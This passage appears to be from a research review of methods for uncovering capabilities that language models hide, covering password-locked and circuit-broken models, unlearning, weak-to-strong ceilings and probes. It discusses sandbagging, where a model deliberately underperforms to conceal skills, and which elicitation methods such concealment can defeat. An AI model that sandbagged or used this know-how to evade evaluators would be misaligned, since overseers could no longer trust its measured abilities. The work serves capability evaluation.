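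Demonstrations of one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds. After training on 512 examples from one branch of mathematics or one level of difficulty, a model recovered its performance on the others. When the researchers locked a single model on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of either skill restored much of its performance on the other. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject. Giving each domain its own password made little difference, although those locks were less clean to begin with. One interpretation in the paper is that "answer correctly" is a more prominent concept in the model than "answer biology questions correctly", so training on any subject tends to restore the general behaviour.

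An evaluator who has demonstrations only of harmless tasks cannot depend on training with them to unlock a hidden skill. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in their locked models, but training on tasks where the models were not underperforming did not.

### Where fine-tuning fell short

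On code critiques, fine-tuning on reference critiques left the model well below its score with the password. The references were correct, since GPT-4 had introduced each error and written the explanation of it, and the model could do the task when given the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think it could not imitate the references well. The critiques that set the ceiling came from a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which had found a better way to write critiques than by imitating the references. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on that version's critiques instead, it came very close to the ceiling.

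An evaluator of an ordinary model could not have run that second test, because it requires samples of the hidden behaviour. They would have seen a score that rose after a few demonstrations and stayed flat as they added hundreds more. That plateau was below the model's actual limit in this case, but the evaluator could easily have mistaken it for the limit. A plateau shows only that more demonstrations of the same kind won't help.

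Fine-tuning also failed to recover the locked models' full ability when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their scores with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. They probably beat Llama 7B because it is hard for a model to copy another model's mistakes exactly, but they copied enough of them that much of their ability stayed hidden. Researchers study this kind of improvement over a weaker teacher as weak-to-strong generalization.

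In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills, including cyberattacks and knowledge related to chemical and biological weapons, by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test. Human demonstrations would have the same problem on any task where the model is better than the people writing them.

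### Rewards in place of demonstrations

An evaluator can use reinforcement learning when nobody can write good demonstrations but somebody can recognize a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several versions. In expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems and the researchers trained it on the best 64 attempts. They repeated this 50 times. In another method, which ran for 12 rounds, the model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems and the researchers trained it to favour the better one.

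Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques, but only when the locked model's answers were good enough to start with. Results were worse on mathematics, where Pythia-1B is so weak that a model imitating it rarely reaches a correct solution. With 640 attempts per round, a model that is correct 1% of the time produces about six successes per round to learn from, while one that is correct once in 10,000 attempts produces about one success every 16 rounds. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning had no successes to reward.

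Reinforcement learning can fail even when the model has the skill, because the model may never try it. Briefly fine-tuning the model on mediocre demonstrations first often helped, presumably because it made successes more common. The experiments may also overstate how well the method works. The weak answers came from a model trained to imitate the strong one, so they contained faint traces of the hidden behaviour that reinforcement learning could build on. An ordinary model's answers might contain fewer.

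### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Hofstätter and colleagues used locked models to compare elicitation methods. They added a second kind, the circuit-broken model, which is trained so that both its answers and its internal activations are disturbed when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden performance of both kinds of model, and activation steering failed on both. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's hidden skill. They found that combining techniques helped, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access.

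An evaluator who only wrote prompts would therefore have been right about the multiple-choice questions and badly wrong about the programming. The researchers had planted the skill in both cases, so a missing skill can't explain the difference.

Two studies from 2026 disagree with parts of this ranking. The first concerns steering, which usually adds a fixed quantity to a model's activations. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that it failed because it didn't move the activations far enough or in the right layers. They recorded activations with and without the password and took the average difference as a direction, v. Then, instead of adding to an activation h, they set its coordinate along v to the value t found when the password was present:

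h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv

In one small model, this coordinate was about −28 without the password and 68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the coordinate reached roughly 31 and then rose steeply. Adding 40 would have brought the coordinate only to 12, so accuracy would have barely changed.

Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, setting the coordinate recovered 94–101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, while fine-tuning recovered 90–103%. On three of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, setting the coordinate recovered 94% and 99% on two but only 44% on the third.

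These figures don't show that an evaluator could have found the skill this way, because the method needs examples of the model performing honestly, and here those came from using the password. Examples from easy science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. Without any use of the password, recovery on those questions fell to about 28%. The experiment does show that the earlier failure of steering was due to the particular method used, and that a small change to the activations could recover nearly everything the password could.

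The second study, *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), examined attention heads, the components that move information between words in a text. The researchers measured how strongly the activity of different heads varied together and identified heads whose activity varied less closely with that of their usual group when the model underperformed. They then either switched those heads off or trained a small adjustment to their output. The table gives the accuracy of four models of the kinds that Hofstätter and colleagues designed, all based on Mistral. "Instruct" versions have had further training to follow instructions.

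| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five answered examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Trained adjustment to selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

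Combining prompting with switching off the heads raised scores by at most 1.4 points over prompting alone. On the locked models, the trained adjustment did much better than fine-tuning, and it was best on the circuit-broken instruct model. But the study doesn't give the scores with the password, so it is unclear what share of the hidden skill even the best method recovered.

The results still show that relying on a single method can be very misleading. On the locked instruct model, full fine-tuning reached 17.8%, while five examples in the prompt reached 51.4%. An evaluator who had followed the advice to fine-tune and tried nothing else would have underestimated the model's ability by at least 33 percentage points.

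The training data may explain why fine-tuning did so badly here when Le and colleagues found that it recovered 90% or more. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, while the released locked models hide knowledge tested by WMDP, a set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Their main experiments also used only four demonstrations, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. If so, a finding that fine-tuning works needs to specify which examples the evaluator had and how many, because the outcome depends on both.

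Hidden skills remain hard to recover from circuit-broken models. Le and colleagues built one such model, and neither their method nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% of the gap, even though the model still did about as well as the original when given the password. They also found a problem with how researchers score such models. On a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, their method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers lowered the figure to 35%. Whether the model knew the other answers depends on whether picking the right letter counts as knowing.

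### Models that have lost the knowledge, or never had it

Researchers can use a locked model to test whether a method misses knowledge, but not whether it adds knowledge, because the model was supposed to already know everything the method brings out. To test for added knowledge, they need models that lack the knowledge or may have lost it.

Unlearning methods are meant to erase particular knowledge from a trained model. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether they do, using facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of separate historical events. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Retraining teaches the model the facts it is trained on but not the others, so any improvement on the remaining fifth has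 to come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the same retraining brought accuracy on the fifth of the facts left out of it back to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy, so the three unlearning methods had mostly hidden the facts. The 88% slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%. Then 88% of its accuracy is about 70%, which recovers about 83% of its original margin over guessing. A model that had forgotten everything would still reach 31% of the original accuracy by guessing.

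Deeb and Roger also checked that the retraining did not itself teach the model the missing answers. They invented people with random birth years and gave the same training to a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score across many runs was 31.2% on the birthdays left out of training, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

In a further test, researchers planted the birthdays in a model until it scored 98%, hid them until it scored 35%, and then retrained it on some of them, which raised the score to 83%. The missing 15 points may be damage from the hiding step rather than knowledge that the method failed to find, because after that step the model scored only 82% on other birthdays it was supposed to keep.

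The design needs facts that are independent of one another, so it doesn't work for a skill like programming, where practice on some problems helps with others. A low score also doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger expect that if a model hid each fact separately, retraining on some would not bring back the rest.

To test for a hidden skill, researchers can compare how fast different models learn it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same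 outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The extra speed therefore came from something left in the bilingual model's weights that could not be seen in its answers. Lee and colleagues got the same result with multiplication and division.

This comparison works because the researchers had a model that never learned Korean. Without one, an evaluator who sees a model reach a good score after 200 training steps can't tell whether that is fast. Making the same kind of comparison for a large commercial model would require pretraining it again without the relevant text.

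In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered out documents related to biological threats, and an otherwise similar model on unfiltered data. The filtered models' scores on tests of this knowledge stayed low through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Models that learned the material and then had it suppressed typically recover it within several hundred steps. The filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they lacked the facts rather than the ability to use them.

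Evaluators can also use filtered models to detect gains that don't come from knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues optimized small disturbances to the models' activations so that the models would answer correctly. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, even for filtered models, but not when the researchers scored each possible answer separately without showing the options. They suspect that the models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice tests. One such trick, always choosing the longest answer, gets 46% on the original set of biology questions. If an elicitation method adds ten points to the score of a model that never learned the subject, an evaluator has reason to discount a similar gain on a model that might have learned it.

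A model can also quickly learn a skill it really lacked. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained without any code in the programming language Rust. Its Rust programs compiled 17.6% of the time, compared with 44.7% for a model trained on the full data. After both models trained on another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, the rates were 37.4% and 41.1%, so the gap had shrunk from 27 percentage points to less than four.

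The biology models stayed behind even after training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, while the Rust model nearly caught up after training on a general mixture. The experiments differ in many ways, but the kind of knowledge probably matters. Rust has a lot in common with other programming languages, so a model that knows those has less left to learn. Facts about particular viruses are harder to guess from the rest of biology. A fast gain is therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge when the material consists of separate facts than when it is similar to something the model can already do.

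### How far planted skills resemble natural ones

In a password-locked model, experimenters train the model to hide a skill it already mostly has. The DeepSeek model learned to program through ordinary training, and fine-tuning then taught it when to show that skill. Using an existing skill is an advantage because knowledge added by fine-tuning can behave differently from knowledge learned in pretraining. In Deeb and Roger's birthday experiments, two of the three unlearning methods brought the recovery rate for facts added by fine-tuning below 35%, although the same methods had mostly failed to remove facts learned in pretraining.

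But the password rule may be much simpler than whatever keeps an ordinary model from using its hidden skills. A locked model was recently trained on thousands of examples of the strong behaviour, so fine-tuning only has to remove the password check. There is no such check to remove in a model that recalls a fact in one direction but not in reverse, or loses track in the middle of a long task. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that hidden skills may be less prominent in ordinary models, which would make them harder to bring out by fine-tuning. Some of their results also suggest that a lock can be fragile. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised the locked model's score, which can only have happened because the training disturbed the lock. They estimate that this effect explains a small part of the main results.

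In a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers, small models that had hidden the skill from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that learned to hide it later. The number was still small, but the result suggests that it is optimistic to expect one demonstration to be enough.

Le and colleagues give more direct evidence that the cause matters. They hid the same kind of knowledge in two ways, by instructing a model to answer wrongly and by fine-tuning it with a password. Directions restored 96–104% of the gap within each kind, but a direction found from the instructed model recovered approximately nothing from the password-locked one. If a method can fail when only the way the skill is hidden changes, success on locked models is weak evidence about failures with unknown causes. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about their own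 success with single demonstrations, and add that the same training sometimes improved models that were hiding nothing.

Experimenters are also limited in which skills they can plant, because they need strong answers to train on and a way to mark the results. Greenblatt and colleagues kept only programming problems that GPT-4 could solve, and every task in these experiments has an answer key, a set of tests or a reference explanation. This means no one can plant the skills that worry evaluators most, which are those that no one has yet seen a model use or whose results no one can check. The experiments with Llama 7B's demonstrations come closest to this situation, because the evaluator's teacher is worse than the model. Fine-tuning was less reliable in those experiments than with good demonstrations.

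A failure caused by the lock itself is also hard to generalize to ordinary models. Circuit-broken models defeat several methods by design, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces the same obstacle. But the lock can't explain the gap in the critique results, because the same locked model came close to its ceiling with one set of good demonstrations and stayed well below it with another. Evaluators of ordinary models also have to choose demonstrations without knowing which kind the model can follow.

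## Fine-tuning on correct labels as the assumed ceiling

An ordinary model has no password that brings out its full performance, so researchers need another way to estimate how much an elicitation method missed. Many fine-tune a second copy of the model on correct answers and treat its score as the ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used this ceiling in experiments that several later studies have copied.

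### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. People might not be able to tell whether such a system's answers were right, so the labels they gave it in training would contain mistakes. No such system existed in 2023, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels and used its score as the ceiling, which they wrote should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows".

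The students almost always beat the small models that had labelled their training data, which Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization. They suggest that the larger model already understands the task from pretraining, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

PGR is 0% for a student that does no better than its supervisor and 100% for one that matches the ceiling.

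The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. On 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. In reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

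Some of the students' errors were copies of their supervisors' errors. To reduce this copying, Burns and colleagues changed the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE, or cross-entropy, measures how far the student's prediction is from a target. In the second term, the target is the student's current prediction rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 early in training, so their own answers counted three times as much as the supervisor's. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

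The method brought out nearly 80% of what GPT-4 knew beyond its supervisor only if the assumed ceiling was correct.

### How a low ceiling flatters a method

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 75%. If the larger model could have reached 90%, the student gained 15 of a possible 30 points, and the true PGR is 50%.

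The corrected PGR is the measured PGR multiplied by (ceiling − weak) / (true maximum − weak), which here is 20/30. The same ten-point error in the ceiling matters more when the measured gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 64% and a ceiling of 65%, PGR is 80%. If the true maximum is 75%, the corrected figure is only 27%.

When researchers compare several methods on one task with the same two models, a ceiling estimate that is too low raises every PGR in the same proportion, so the ranking of the methods doesn't change. The ranking can change when they average PGR over several tasks. Suppose the measured gap is 20 points on one task and 2 points on another. Method A gains 10 points on the first task and 1 on the second, for an average PGR of 50%. Method B gains 8 and 2, for an average of 70%. If the model could have gained 20 points on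 both tasks, the correct averages would be 27.5% for A and 25% for B, so A would rank higher.

PGR also depends on its baseline, the weak model's score. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, object to this baseline because a strong model with no fine-tuning can easily beat a weak model that has had some. They instead use the strong model's score when it is only prompted. If that score were 72% in the first example, training on weak labels would have added 3 of a possible 8 points, or 37.5%, although PGR is 75%. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

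### Do other methods beat the ceiling?

If a different method gets a higher score from the same model without teaching it anything, the ceiling was too low. The results so far are mixed, and some support weaker conclusions than they seem to.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, looked for the cheapest way to bring out a model's knowledge. They priced a correct label at 1 unit and a small model's label at 0.1, then trained Llama-3-8B on the mixture that gave the best accuracy for the budget. Putting two worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at the same cost. Whether the examples had correct labels made little difference, so they probably helped the model recognize the task rather than supplying knowledge.

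The prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of 65 units, where the best choice was to spend everything on about 650 weak labels. This 5-point gain shows that a student trained on weak labels had missed something, but it is little evidence about the ceiling. With roughly 4,100 units, all spent on correct labels, the prompt raised accuracy from 87% to 88%, which is within the margin of error.

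In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward models, some students appear to beat the ceiling. The study used six datasets of preferences between replies and two pairs of models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. Students trained in the ordinary way finished 1.01 points below the ceiling on average. The researchers' own method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty when the student's activations drift too far from those of the original model. Students trained with it finished 0.11 points above the ceiling.

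An average lead of 0.11 points is tiny, and it may be even smaller. For one of the twelve combinations of dataset and model family, the full results list an accuracy of 77.84%, but the gain reported elsewhere in the paper implies 77.26%. With the lower number, the average lead is about 0.07 points. The lead also depends on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Without it, the ANCHOR students score about 0.3 points below the ceiling on average.

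PKU-SafeRLHF is much better evidence than the average, because the ceiling there is clearly too low. The larger Llama model scored 89.3% on the PKU test questions after training on PKU's own correct labels, and this was the official ceiling. The same base model scored 96.5% on those questions when trained instead on correct labels from RAIL, a different dataset about harmless replies that is less than a third the size. Even the small Llama model reached 93.6% after training on RAIL, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. The PKU training labels may be noisy, or may follow a slightly different standard from the test labels.

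### Training with no outside labels

It is also possible to fine-tune a model on labels it has produced itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

To calculate P, the researchers leave out each example's label in turn, show the model all the other labelled examples, and take the log of the probability it gives to the missing label. P is the sum of these logs. P is high when each label is easy to predict from the others, as it would be if they all followed one idea, such as mathematical correctness. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both marked true. Without I, the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label. α sets the weight of P relative to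 I.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers U, to avoid getting stuck, but does this less and less often as it goes on. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on labels from outside:

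| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math word problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | Correct |
| Telling true claims from common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | Correct |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | Correct |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | One person's judgment per example |

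Models fine-tuned on ICM's labels scored within about a point of models fine-tuned on correct labels on three tasks, and didn't outscore them on any. ICM's labels did better only than the human labels on Alpaca. Each human training label there came from one person, while the test labels were the majority view of four people, so the human-trained model learned from noisier labels than the ones it was tested on.

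The three near-ties are evidence that these ceilings are not too high. ICM used no outside answers and got almost the same score, so the correct labels can't have taught the model very much. The near-ties are weaker evidence that the ceilings are not too low, because both copies of the model were trained the same way and had to answer true or false immediately. The GSM8K and TruthfulQA training sets also had only 2,560 examples each, and in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, scores from training on correct labels kept rising well beyond that size.

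Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM had to fail. They made pairs of poems, counted whichever one mentioned the sun as better, and asked the model to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model can presumably tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but it could not have learned from the unlabelled poems that this was the criterion. A model can learn from correct labels what the task is as well as what the answers are, so when a label-free method falls short of the ceiling, it may have failed to identify the task rather than failed to draw out the model's knowledge.

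### Why correct labels can leave knowledge behind

Fine-tuning on correct labels can underestimate what a model knows, and the simplest reason is that there are too few labels. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning reached 77% accuracy with a budget of about 257 units, 82% with 1,025 and 87% with 4,097. A researcher who stopped at the middle budget would have set the ceiling at least five points too low. The number of labels needed also depends on the model. On MMLU, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3-8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. A ceiling based on a fixed number of labels may therefore underestimate small models more than large ones and distort comparisons between them.

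Labels that researchers treat as correct may also contain errors, especially for hard questions. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that people with physics PhDs, or studying for them, get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized physics problems wrong. To test whether easy examples could replace hard ones, they trained or prompted models with easy science, trivia and math questions, then tested them on hard ones. Easy examples usually produced 70–100% of the improvement that hard examples did over a prompt with no examples. They did better than hard examples when the hard labels contained more errors, or when the same budget bought more easy examples.

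Hase and colleagues think this works because easy data brings out what the model already knows at all levels of difficulty. If so, estimating a model's ceiling doesn't always require correct labels for the hardest questions, and imperfect labels can make the estimate too low. But when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on moderately hard puzzles but did no better on the hardest ones than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

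Training on hard questions can make a model worse even when every label is correct. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct labels but left out questions above a chosen level of difficulty, keeping the number of examples the same. As they raised the limit, the smaller models improved at first and then got worse, generally once the training set included questions too hard for them to fit. For these models, the ceiling estimated from questions of every difficulty was therefore lower than the one estimated from easier questions. On some of the 22 language datasets, larger models also did worse than smaller ones after training on correct labels, though it seems unlikely that the larger models knew less.

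Students also overfit. Their true accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as they began to fit their supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping each student at its peak accuracy would have given a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. The researchers needed the correct labels to find that peak, so the result shows how much overfitting hurt but doesn't provide a usable way to prevent it.

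Poor training settings are also a likely cause, but the evidence is indirect. Burns and colleagues tuned settings such as the learning rate only on smaller models and eight of the datasets. This kept GPT-4 and the other datasets as a fair test, but it means they didn't look for the settings that would give GPT-4 its highest ceiling. In a separate study by Morris and colleagues, training very few parameters occasionally scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning, which suggests that an ordinary training run isn't always the best one.

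Adding a training step can also raise the ceiling. On the reward-modelling task, Burns and colleagues first trained the model to predict the text of the replies, without telling it which ones people had preferred. This improved both the students and the models trained on correct labels. The earlier ceiling was therefore probably too low, although some of the replies came from people or stronger models and may have taught the model something it didn't know. Burns and colleagues rightly gave the ceiling model the same extra step, and PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. If they had kept the old ceiling, the improvement would have looked larger than it was.

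The ceiling may also be too low because the model could not reason step by step before answering. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the part of GPT-4 that produces words with a small two-output classifier, so the model had to answer without writing anything first. Hase and colleagues found that models did much better with step-by-step reasoning on GSM8K and on StrategyQA, a set of trivia questions that require combining several facts. On tasks like these, a model that must answer immediately will score well below what it can do. Many of the 22 language tasks need less reasoning, so the loss there may be small, but nobody can tell from the ceiling score alone.

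### When fine-tuning damages what the model knew

Fine-tuning on correct answers can also make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tested five Llama models on questions about facts from Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they measured how often each model completed each fact correctly and sorted the facts into five groups, ranging from those the model never completed to those it completed more than three quarters of the time. They then fine-tuned copies of each model on correct answers from one group at a time and tested them on new facts from all five groups.

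The models generally did best after training on only 240 examples. When Llama-3-8B trained on facts it had never completed correctly, going from 240 examples to 1,920 lowered its accuracy by 8.86 points. The paper also reports a fall of nearly 14%, but that figure seems to compare 1,920 unfamiliar facts with 240 half-familiar ones, so it combines the effects of adding examples and using less familiar facts.

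Much of the loss was on facts the model had known well. After training on 1,920 unfamiliar facts, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 83% of the questions in the best-known group, compared with 93% after training on 1,920 familiar ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 72% and 90%. All the training labels in these runs were correct.

The researchers then restored the original values of the weights that fine-tuning had changed most. For the Llama-3-8B model trained on 1,920 unfamiliar facts, resetting 40% of the weights raised accuracy from 45.0% to 55.4%. Resetting weights can't teach a model anything, so the original model must already have had the knowledge behind this gain. Resetting 60% of the weights reduced accuracy to under 2%.

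The same base model scored between 45% and 62% after training on 1,920 correct answers, depending on which facts it was trained on and what share of its weights was reset. The researchers compared different shares on the test questions, so the highest scores may be slightly too high, but small resets helped in every group. A researcher who had trained only on unfamiliar facts and reported 45% as the ceiling would have underestimated it by at least 17 points.

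This experiment concerns recall of separate facts, so it doesn't show how much damage fine-tuning did in Burns and colleagues' yes-or-no tasks. The ANCHOR results suggest that fine-tuning also does some damage in reward modelling, since limiting how far a student's activations could drift generally improved its accuracy.

### What the ceiling is good for

There is still a good case for keeping this ceiling. A developer who has only weak labels may want to know how much accuracy they would gain by paying for correct ones and changing nothing else. Fine-tuning on correct labels measures that gain exactly. In the first example, the gain is five points, even if another method could have taken the model to 90%. The ceiling is also easy to reproduce, and it gives different research groups a common basis for comparison when nobody knows the true maximum. It becomes misleading when researchers treat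 the score as a measure of everything the model knows.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, has suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already be close to eliciting everything the model knows about the tasks it tested. The group repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising Llama-3-8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The group then tried several changes, including having the student relabel its own training data, altering the loss and filtering out suspicious labels, but none gave a consistent improvement. The most promising was a loss that rewards the student's confidence in its own answers. It did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

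That conclusion is too strong. The failed improvements show only that those particular changes don't help, and all of them used the same weak labels. If an ordinary student's answers reflected everything it knew, the correct labels must have taught the model something new wherever the ceiling was higher than the student's score. Mallen and Belrose argue against this for very similar tasks. They observe that a few dozen or a few hundred examples often improve a model's answers to unrelated questions, and think the best explanation is that the model had learned most of the task in pretraining. Their two-example prompt also added 5 points with the same pair of models and only weak labels, although those students had trained on just 650 examples.

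Theory also gives reasons to expect a student to fall short of what it knows. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, prove that fine-tuning a strong model on weak labels has fundamental limitations, which an approach based on refining the weak supervision can overcome. With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels perfectly will reproduce every mistake its supervisor makes, so its PGR will be zero. More training on weak labels can therefore pull a student down towards its supervisor, while more training on correct labels usually raises the ceiling. A low PGR may only mean that the student learned to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes.

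### When a student beats the ceiling

A student's score above the ceiling may reflect hidden knowledge or just luck. The reward-model study has examples of both. When the larger Qwen model was trained on the Anthropic Helpful dataset, its supervisor scored 71.05% and the ceiling model 71.31%, a gap of only 0.26 points. Each model's scores typically varied by about 0.7 points between training runs. The ordinary student scored 71.50%, which gives a PGR of 173%. Its 0.19-point lead over the ceiling is noise, since the standard error of that difference is about 0.4 points with three runs of each model.

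The ANCHOR student scored 73.80% on the same test, for a PGR of more than 1,000%. That PGR is meaningless because it comes from dividing by a gap that may not exist. But the student beat the ceiling by 2.49 points, about four times the standard error of the difference, so the lead is unlikely to be due to random variation between training runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that variation, and the choice of test questions adds some error, though both models answered the same questions.

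Even a real lead over the ceiling is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the comparison is fair. The ANCHOR students were trained with a penalty that the ceiling models apparently lacked, so their lead may show only that the ceiling models would have scored higher with the same penalty. A student can also gain information from its supervisor, which has usually trained on correct labels for a different part of the dataset and passes on some of what it learned there through its own labels. If the ceiling model never saw that part, the student had information that the ceiling model didn't.

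A student's lead over the ceiling model is most convincing when it is several times larger than the variation between runs, appears on more than one dataset, and remains after the ceiling model has had the same data and training method. If it does, the correct labels were limiting the model's performance. But a student that stays below the ceiling is not evidence that the ceiling is high enough. In the password-locked experiments, training on correct reference critiques left models well below a score they were known to be capable of, and a student trained on weaker critiques could easily have scored even lower.

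## Reading knowledge from a model's internal activations

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can damage the knowledge it is supposed to bring out. A probe reads the model's activations without changing its weights. Several studies have found probes that are more accurate than the model's own answers, and have treated the difference in accuracy as a measure of hidden knowledge.

### How a linear probe works

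At each layer of a language model, the activation for a given word is a list of numbers, h, often several thousand long. A linear probe multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs the model on statements labeled true or false, records h for each one, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Researchers usually train one probe per layer, choose the best layer using one set of held-out examples, and report its score on another.

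If half the test statements are true, guessing scores 50%. A probe that scores 90% shows that a weighted sum of the activations separates most true statements from false ones. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it answers, or that the probe detects truth rather than something that often accompanies it, such as familiar wording.

Many studies report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on where the cutoff between "true" and "false" falls.

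### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea of hidden knowledge into a test. They start with a scoring method, which is any rule that uses the model to give a number to a proposed answer. They then pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

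The full definition averages K over every phrasing of the question, but the experiments used only one phrasing. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

External scoring methods use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, while internal methods can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

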